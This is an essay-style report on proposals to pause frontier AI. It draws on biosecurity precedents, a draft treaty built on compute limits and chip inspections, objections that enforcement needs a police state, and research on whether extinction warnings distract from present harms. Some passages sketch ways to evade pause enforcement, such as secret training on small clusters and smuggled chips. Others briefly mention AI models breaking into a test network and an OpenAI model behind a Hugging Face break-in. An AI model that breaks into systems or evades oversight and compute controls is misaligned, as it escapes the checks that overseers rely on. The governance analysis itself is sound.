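In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it deadlier or more contagious. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It followed experiments that made bird flu able to spread between ferrets and a series of accidents at federal laboratories. About 20 projects had to stop, though officials later exempted roughly half.

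Researchers with private or foreign money could legally carry on, so the main disputes were about what the pause covered. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its bat coronavirus experiments fell under the pause. EcoHealth said they did not, and NIH agreed but required EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a later experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker. Much of this became public only through congressional inquiries and lawsuits over government records.

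The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Nobody can say whether the pause prevented an accident. It lasted three years because a single funder paid for most of the American work and companies had little reason to take over research that, as Cobb notes, has no commercial use. The review did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for this research.

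### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until it was safe and society broadly agreed, but they had no power to stop anyone. In 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls in Shenzhen, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from his experiment was born later.

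A reporter for MIT Technology Review exposed the project after finding it listed in a public Chinese register of clinical trials. The scientist had prepared his own publicity because he expected praise. Several American researchers had known of his plans, but none had warned the public.

He Jiankui did not benefit from breaking the rules. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him heavily, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In 2019 Berg and other prominent scientists called for a temporary worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. Cobb writes that most countries prohibit it and that later summits have opposed it. No one has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo.

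That restraint is under pressure. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to develop embryo editing, and in November 2026 South Africans were debating whether to allow it. Embryo editing might spread the way "three-person IVF", a fertility treatment that uses DNA from a second woman, has. The United States prohibits the treatment, but in 2026 the medical news outlet STAT found that clinics in countries without such rules now offer it routinely.

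### What made restraint easier or harder

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI. Its entries are rough judgments.

| Case | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Cost of entry | Penalties for continuing | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Dozens of states | Very low | Moderate for a state | Almost none | High in Soviet eyes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small group of laboratories | Low, though colleagues talked | Low for a trained biologist | Disapproval, later loss of funds | Possible, but left off the agenda |
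| Gain-of-function research | A few specialised laboratories | Good for publicly funded work | Fairly high | Loss of funds | Some |
| Heritable gene editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until someone announces a birth | Low | Prison in some countries | Very little |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mostly in two countries | High for large data centres, low for new methods | Very high but falling | None for ignoring a pause | High |

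The Soviet Union, the government that cheated on a large scale, wanted weapons and faced no inspections, but it never used the weapons it gained. Where the work had little military value, most people held back even when nobody was checking. He Jiankui did not, and he was sentenced to prison. Four cases from one science cannot prove a rule, but they give little support to the idea that cheats generally benefit.

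Like biological weapons, frontier AI has military value, so the great powers have strong reasons to cheat on a pause. It could also make far more money than the recombinant DNA patent did. Frontier training is harder to hide, though, which is its main advantage for enforcement. A weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary vaccine plant, whereas a frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Few companies can afford one, so inspectors would have few places to watch. A pause that relied on trust would probably fail as the convention did, but an AI agreement might be able to include the inspections that the convention lacks.

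### How inspectors could check a pause

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) set out such a system in detail in a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until developers can do so safely, which they think might take decades. In their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The two countries could each use their own intelligence services to check on the other.

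The draft measures training compute in arithmetic operations. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. These limits are low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Open developers would therefore have to stop too, so criminals could not simply wait for them to catch up.

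To enforce the limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. New chips would be easier to track because so few factories make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are powerful AI chips, would have to keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

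Such a small cluster could still do some training in secret, but slowly. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

Inspectors would check whether the chips in the monitored buildings were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. At first they would have to do this in person. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of the checking, so inspections could be less frequent. For approved training runs, inspectors would also check that developers used only methods on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method could be a sign of forbidden research.

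### Why limits on computing power wear out

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year. A model that needs C operations today would then need

C / 3^t

operations after t years. The table applies this to a model at the draft's upper limit, trained on the 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring.

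| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | About two years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | About 11 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | About nine days |

After a little over four years, the same model would fall below the lower limit, and anyone could train it without approval. By then, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need only 10^24, which the agreement would allow with approval. If the number of operations needed fell sixfold a year instead of threefold, both changes would take about two and a half years.

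Sudden advances are harder to plan for. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could make the limits too high before governments had time to lower them.

Even with steady progress, governments that kept lowering the limits would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues are not sure this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. They would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, few enough for governments to monitor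 through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections.

This is probably the weakest part of the plan. A data centre is hard to hide, but a researcher can have an idea anywhere and test it on a few chips. The number of skilled people will also matter less if the leading companies automate AI research, which their employees warned in July 2026 might happen soon. Interviews with human experts would then miss some of the work, so inspectors would also have to examine what existing models are doing.

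### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause would fail if only cautious countries joined. They estimate that if America stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China both stopped, some other developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The coalition would offer its members security and access to AI for permitted uses, and would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. The main text does not specify how far those means could go. Yudkowsky had written in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, a proposal that Orrell, Thierer and Meserole criticised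 in their reply to the pause letter.

Sanctions would work better against a small country than against China or America, the two leaders in AI. If either left the agreement openly, the other could hardly cut off its computing power, because the departing country would already have large data centres full of chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such a country might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips would allow more time to respond, but people would lose the AI services that run on them. The draft agreement keeps the chips and relies on inspectors to notice a violation early.

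### What exists at the end of 2026

Governments and companies already have some of the tools needed to enforce a pause. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is ten times the draft treaty's upper limit, and exceeding it triggers extra duties but no ban. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate where a chip is. Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, though with the company's permission and without the powers of a treaty inspector.

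No international body keeps a register of AI chips, and no agreement lets the United States or China inspect the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that methods for checking remotely what a chip is doing were still at an early stage, and that owners could probably get around them if inspectors did not know where the chips were. If Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories use smuggled chips, existing controls cannot reliably track even new chips.

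Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Off Switch" for the complete set of laws, institutions and technology needed to enforce a pause. They argue that countries should build it even if they disagree about when to use it. This makes the proposal easier to accept, since a government that opposes a pause today might still want the option in an emergency. Building the Off Switch would also remove one of the critics' best arguments, that nobody could tell whether rivals had stopped.

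The longer governments wait, however, the more an agreement has to control. The draft controls training but leaves people free to run existing models, which makes sense only if those models are not too dangerous to use. Once a model can cause a catastrophe or speed up AI research by itself, inspectors must also control who runs it and for what. Models already on the market can break into AISI's hardest test network, so an agreement written now would probably need stricter controls on existing models than the draft contains.

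### The power needed to enforce a long pause

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that an organisation strong enough to stop every violation of a pause could itself be dangerous. He is not the Peter Barnett who worked on the "Off Switch" proposal. He was arguing against an indefinite pause and was unsure about a brief one. He thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through open-ended legal restrictions.

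Matthew Barnett argues that a pause meant to be short could become indefinite because no one can prove that a new AI system is safe. If governments demand proof before they lift the pause, they may wait for decades. He compares this with Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The moratorium was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent withdrawal. The draft by Scher and colleagues could have the same problem, since it has no end date and they leave the conditions for lifting the pause to further debate.

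He then argues that a pause would be hard to enforce. A country that broke a worldwide pause could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to get rid of tax havens even though the rewards for running one are much smaller. The cost of training would also keep falling. Even if a ban on making chips raised their price elevenfold, he estimates that about a decade of hardware progress could cancel the increase. To keep the pause going, governments would have to monitor more and more people and suppress the exchange of ideas about algorithms. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that the habits of such a state might outlast the pause.

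He would still consider a global police state the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023, however, he found the evidence for such a catastrophe too abstract. He preferred compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for releasing powerful systems.

One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. On this view, a pause that proved too hard to enforce would end, and it could still have done some good. Matthew Barnett answered that he did not consider a totalitarian world government so unlikely. The reader's argument is persuasive for democracies, whose voters can remove a government that goes too far, but less so for countries that already watch their citizens closely and might welcome another reason to do it.

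Another reader argued that a moratorium need not stop all progress. Governments could keep strict rules on dangerous systems while approving safe ones, much as they ban nuclear tests but allow nuclear power. That would reduce the reward for cheating, because countries could get many of AI's benefits legally. Governments would still need a way to tell safe systems from dangerous ones, and Matthew Barnett expects the pause to drag on because of this problem.

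Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse their system, but they consider the present course more dangerous. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse by giving inspectors narrow powers, sharing control among several countries and making the process transparent. Barnett and Scher, who favour an internationally agreed halt, compare four possible futures and rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule under a halt as medium. They rate the risk the same under light regulation and higher under an American government project to build superintelligence first.

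Countries have kept the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the widespread bans on human cloning in place for decades without a world government, which is some evidence that an AI pause could be enforced. But a country could gain far more from advanced AI than from cloning a person, and a better algorithm is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

The power needed to enforce a pause therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts. For a year or two, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and the factories that supply them, which would affect few people outside the industry. Over decades, they would have to stop the spread of better training methods or watch ordinary computers. Matthew Barnett's objection is much stronger against a pause lasting decades than against the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

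## Whether pause calls draw attention away from governance

No government has agreed to a pause, so critics ask what harm a campaign for one does if it fails. When they call it a distraction, they can mean any of three things, and they may be right about one and wrong about the others. They can mean that the public and the press stop noticing the harm AI already does, that legislators waste time on a demand they will never grant, or that fear of future systems leads governments to write the wrong rules, which also suit the largest companies.

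### Harms the letter left out

The Future of Life Institute's letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In March 2023 the four replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They said the letter ignored harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to build their products, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, including artists, gig workers and those traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

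They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" was itself harmful because it encourages people to trust whatever a chatbot tells them and, when something goes wrong, to blame the machine instead of the company that built it. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a narrower complaint in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published by AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the letter's signatories that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks, but thought the letter described a speculative version of each. For example, the signatories feared a flood of deliberate propaganda, while Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about careless use of ordinary AI tools.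 The news site CNET had used such a tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* explains how one danger might draw attention away from another. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from each other about where to direct it. But concern about extinction could instead take attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, and worry about one of AI's dangers could make people more alert to the others.

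### What readers thought after reading about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested which of these happens. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

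One group in each experiment read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate risks to society, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

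Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Not every study included every question. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
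| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (Study 2) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (Study 2) | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, while concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The only result that fits the distraction objection is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any such effect is probably small. Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential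 ones, whatever they had read.

Rating scales don't force participants to choose, though. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but an editor who puts one on the front page has to leave something else off. The first two studies also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. Participants also read only five headlines before answering, whereas a campaign can last for years. The headlines were about existential risk, not a pause. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

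### What newspapers printed

Editors decide how much news coverage each AI risk gets. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 16,312 English-language news articles about AI's negative effects for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. The articles were published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51 per cent covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 33 per cent covered legal harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7 per cent covered existential risk, though an article could count in several categories.

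These figures don't suggest that coverage of extinction risk pushed present harms out of the news, even in the period of the two best-known warnings. But one present harm, environmental damage, appeared in under 2 per cent of the articles, while existential risk appeared in about four times as many. The percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the articles and made many mistakes. They also count a front-page story the same as a short item inside.

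*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) supports part of the critics' case. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of AI articles that used the language of danger rose from 38 to 45 per cent. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which risks they meant. Such vague alarm does little to help readers understand biased hiring software or stolen artwork. But ChatGPT came out before the pause letter, so the letter can't have caused the whole change.

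*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) is a small study of 74 opinion articles about AI from Swedish newspapers, the latest from October 2023. It found that the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Sweden is a good place to look for distraction caused by the pause letter because the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the letter, is well known there and sometimes appears in the national media as an expert.

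The clearest example of the press favouring the pause letter comes from Canada. An essay in The Conversation, published soon after the letter, complained that two other open letters, one from artists and one from civil liberties organisations, had received less attention. Both called for stronger AI governance. The complaint about news judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the two letters would have received more coverage without the pause letter.

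### Before and after the warnings of 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, compared attention, money and policy before and after the warnings of spring 2023. He acknowledged that he was closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. He thought no single piece of his evidence was conclusive, but that together the evidence gave some reason to doubt the distraction objection.

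Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright were all more common after the warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings. Grunewald also estimated how a rise in searches about existential risk affected other searches, and most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, seemed to increase. Interest in copyright fell moderately, by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk, though people search for copyright for many reasons besides AI. On Twitter, several of the best-known critics, including Bender and Narayanan, gained followers faster than before.

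Funding for the critics' organisations grew as well. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. It also raised its yearly support for Gebru's research institute, DAIR, by about two-thirds. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so they may have decided on some of this funding before the warnings.

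Work on existential risk has had more money than work on present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that disputes one of the main arguments for existential risk, notes that the Future of Life Institute alone received over $600 million to work on existential risk. To show that this funding is a distraction, critics would need evidence that donors would otherwise have given some of it to work on present harms.

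On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Britain's international AI summit in November fits the critics' view better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

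Comparing attention before and after a warning can't isolate the warning's effect, even with more data of the same kind, because ChatGPT was drawing people's attention to AI anyway. Suppose journalists spend 100 hours a week on AI's dangers, 80 of them on present harms. After a warning about extinction, they spend 200 hours, with 60 per cent, or 120 hours, on present harms. Present harms seem to have gained 40 hours. But if ChatGPT alone would have raised the total to 160 hours, with 80 per cent still on present harms, they would have received 128 hours, so the warning reduced their coverage by eight hours. Grunewald's figures make a collapse in attention to present harms very unlikely, but they can't rule out a small loss like this one.

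### Legislators' time

Buolamwini warned in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones would shift both resources and "legislative attention". Narayanan and Kapoor argued that "feel-good interventions" such as a pause distracted from difficult debates. Their example was taxing AI companies to fund the arts, which they said governments lacked the political will even to consider. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

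These critics can be right only if legislators spent a lot of time on a pause or on existential risk and had better rules to work on instead. The US Senate is one place to test this. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings, with 15 hours of testimony, that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter. But the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", and the subcommittee devoted one hearing to journalism and another to election deepfakes.

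Leach agrees with the critics that the senators neglected present harms, but attributes this to testimony promoting AI rather than to fear of extinction. Witnesses, most of them from the technology industry, promised enormous benefits, described AI as unstoppable and warned against losing America's lead, and the senators largely accepted these claims. Supporters of a pause also promoted AI's benefits. Russell, for example, told the senators that AI with general human abilities could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Still, the belief that AI was unstoppable weakened the case for a pause as much as the case for other strict rules.

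State governments seem to have paid even less attention to existential risk. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports by 18 state committees on AI, all but one from 2023 or later. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61 per cent of the reports, misinformation in 44 per cent, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in only 13 per cent. No committee discussed AI pursuing its own goals. The committees gave more space to AI's benefits than to any of its risks.

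Parliaments elsewhere show a similar preference. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of AI debate that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 per cent. Politicians were also talking more about AI in general, so speeches about AI and work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, but remained below 1 per cent. Of the responses proposed in these speeches, 55 per cent were to invest in AI or help people adopt it, and 22 per cent were to regulate or restrict it.

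In all three studies, present harms seem to compete for attention mainly with hopes of growth. Warnings about extinction may still take up legislators' time. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes the bill as aimed largely at existential risks. The people who worked on it could have worked on something else. But the bill would have set safety rules for developers, so that time went to regulation, not to a pause.

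Migineishvili and colleagues describe how Congress did have to deal with a moratorium, but on regulation rather than AI itself. The Trump administration proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and Congress rejected the proposal. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the building of new AI data centres. Sanders, at least, was also concerned about workers. A few months earlier, he had published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs.

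### How to find out what legislators gave up

Nobody has measured how legislators would have spent their time without the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show this, because a voter can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee that holds a hearing on one may have to postpone the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, also concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

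Researchers could start with the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg collected, about 19,400 of which mention AI or related technologies. They could sort these by the danger discussed and check whether speeches about present harms became rarer after each major warning. They would need to add speeches from before 2023, because the collection begins less than three months before the pause letter. They could also compare countries where the letter received a lot of coverage with countries where it received little.

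Speeches are only part of a legislator's work, so researchers would also need committee calendars and records of how staff spent their time. They could see from the calendars whether a debate on superintelligence had replaced a hearing on a facial recognition bill. A randomised experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could brief one group of legislators about extinction and another about present harms, give a third group no briefing, and then track the bills and amendments each group sponsored.

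### The containment mindset

Even if legislators have time for everything, they might write the wrong rules. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the pause letter for a "containment mindset", which treats AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning. They argue that containment would fail because many people already know how to build language models, which cost far less to build than nuclear weapons. In 2023, a laptop from 2020 could run a model of roughly GPT-3's class.

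Narayanan and Kapoor think that trying to contain AI would also do harm. If people see a model as dangerous, its developer has a respectable reason to keep it secret. OpenAI had already cited the danger of propaganda as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4. Secrecy makes it harder for academics to find security flaws. Exaggerated warnings also make the companies seem to possess "otherworldly tools". Narayanan and Kapoor would rather regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical program.

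Some of these criticisms have held up well. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, and nobody can recall them once they are released. A limit on training compute would also miss many of the harms that Gebru and colleagues describe. Software that screens migrants or manages gig workers needs far less computing power than a frontier model, so a government that regulated only frontier models would leave these people unprotected.

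Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument look weaker in 2026. They expected new risks to come mainly from the applications that people built around models. But GPT-6 Astra broke into a test network that had kept out an earlier model, so a new model can bring new dangers by itself. Product safety rules might also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because the OpenAI model mainly responsible was not on sale. Pauses and product safety rules each miss some risks that the other could address.

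The letter can't have caused OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 either, since the model came out eight days before the letter's date. Companies may still use warnings about AI to justify secrecy. Whether rules meant to contain AI favour those companies depends partly on whether the rules give outside researchers access to it.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The essay in The Conversation raises the concern that warnings about extinction would rush a bad law through, whereas most critics who call such warnings a distraction fear that they will delay useful laws. The Canadian government had responded to the pause letter by pointing to its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a bill meant to regulate AI across the economy. The essay calls AIDA an important step but argues that the government had to consult the people AI affects before putting the law into practice. Otherwise,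 auditing might go to institutions that already stood to profit from AI, and the law might favour "the same few firms" that led the field.

Parliament did not rush to pass AIDA. The government introduced it in June 2022, according to Attard-Frost's *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2025). In January 2025, 21 months after the pause letter, a committee was still going clause by clause through the larger bill that contained it, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* explains that the bill ended when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament on 6 January.

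The complaint about consultation was sound, but it had little to do with the letter. The government introduced AIDA nine months before the letter appeared, and many people objected to the lack of significant consultation beforehand, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. The letter may have given ministers an extra reason to hurry, but if so, it had little effect. The bill died because of a political crisis unrelated to AI.

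Canada's later agenda doesn't suggest a fixation on superintelligence. In June 2026 the government published a new AI strategy, which critics said lacked teeth, according to *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (McLauchlan, 2026). *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the government also introduced a privacy bill and a ban on social media for children under 16. Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* describes proposed measures to reduce harmful content from chatbots and help users who might hurt themselves or others. These policies address present harms, though the government took more than three years after the pause letter to get this far.

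### Where the two agendas overlap

Defenders of the pause letter point out that it asked for audits, oversight and liability as well as a pause. Gebru and colleagues accepted part of this argument before defenders made it, since they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had proposed some of them in their own paper. Both sides also thought that unelected technology leaders should not decide AI's future, though Gebru and colleagues didn't want academics to decide it either. The table compares the main proposals.

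| Measure | Pause letter of March 2023 | Critics | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for synthetic media | Wanted watermarks | Gebru and colleagues want synthetic media always to be recognisable | No |
| Liability | Wanted it for harm that AI causes | Gebru and colleagues want developers to answer for their products' output | No |
| Audits | Wanted audits and certification | The Conversation essay fears that established firms would profit from them | Only over who does the auditing |
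| Publishing training data and model designs | Not among its main demands | Gebru and colleagues want it to be compulsory | Possibly, if secrecy protects dangerous models |
| Rules for particular products | Not its focus | Narayanan and Kapoor prefer these | No |
| A stop to training above GPT-4 | Its central demand | Narayanan and Kapoor call broad moratoriums counterproductive | Yes |

Most of these measures could go into the same law. Some critics also share the worry about the future. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch want the debate to concentrate on who is responsible for AI, but they write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they take long-term risks seriously too.

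Both agendas need audits, but they could compete for the people who carry them out. An essay in TIME argues that outside audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems that evade human control. These audits involve different work, since an auditor checks hiring software for bias by comparing how it treats applicants from different groups, but may have to test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour inside the company before its release. A regulator with 20 inspectors would have to divide them between the two jobs, even if everyone had supported the law requiring both.

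Disclosure is harder to reconcile with security. If companies published their models' designs, outsiders could examine them for bias, but criminals and hostile states might find the models easier to copy. Companies could give the sensitive details only to auditors and publish the rest, including where their training data came from. That would help artists find out whether a company had used their work, but independent academics would still depend on auditors for some of the information they want.

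The two sides disagree most clearly about a pause, though less than their language suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that stopping new models does nothing about harm from existing ones. But Gebru and colleagues also object to the race towards ever larger systems and deny that society's only choice is "how fast to run". A pause would not pay the artists or protect the gig workers they want to help, but it would interrupt that race.

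## Whether public alarm leads to regulation

The defenders' reply that public alarm leads governments to regulate depends on three steps. A warning makes the public more worried about AI, the worry moves AI up the political agenda, and officials act while the attention lasts. Any step can fail. Voters may worry about AI but vote on food prices, and legislators may hold hearings for years without passing a law.

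### How a problem gets onto the agenda

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts know about a problem but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who expect a quick solution. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Their interest declines, and eventually another problem replaces this one in the news. Downs added that agencies and programmes set up during the alarm often keep working after the public has lost interest.

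In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the events that set off such alarms. He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and policymakers learn of it at about the same time as the public. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the amount of damage did not determine how much policy changed. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Hurricanes did far more damage but led to less policy change, partly because few organised experts and campaigners were pressing for new policies when they struck.

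A warning about future AI describes harm that has not happened, so it is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. But campaigners can have proposals ready for officials to use after an incident, and can persuade people to see the incident as a sign of worse to come. Birkland's work suggests that both are important. On this weaker version of the public alarm reply, warnings lead to regulation mainly when something goes wrong soon afterwards.

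### Why people signed the 2023 letter

In spring 2023, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they wrote to 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter, but they all thought AI was moving too fast.

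Some of them hoped to make it easier for developers to slow down. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Others were trying to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Several also wanted to get the public's attention. They disagreed about whether governments would respond sensibly. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, was encouraged by how quickly the US government was moving but expected officials to "probably mess it up". He said that many people in computing believe "you need the first catastrophe to regulate".

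A critic who calls the letter a failure because nobody paused is judging it by a test few of these signatories would have used. However, the people who replied may not be typical of those who signed. They also gave their reasons after the letter had become famous, when it was natural to say they had wanted attention all along.

### The policies of 2023

In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Both of the famous warnings of 2023 appeared between the two surveys, but OpenAI also released GPT-4 in that period and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time.

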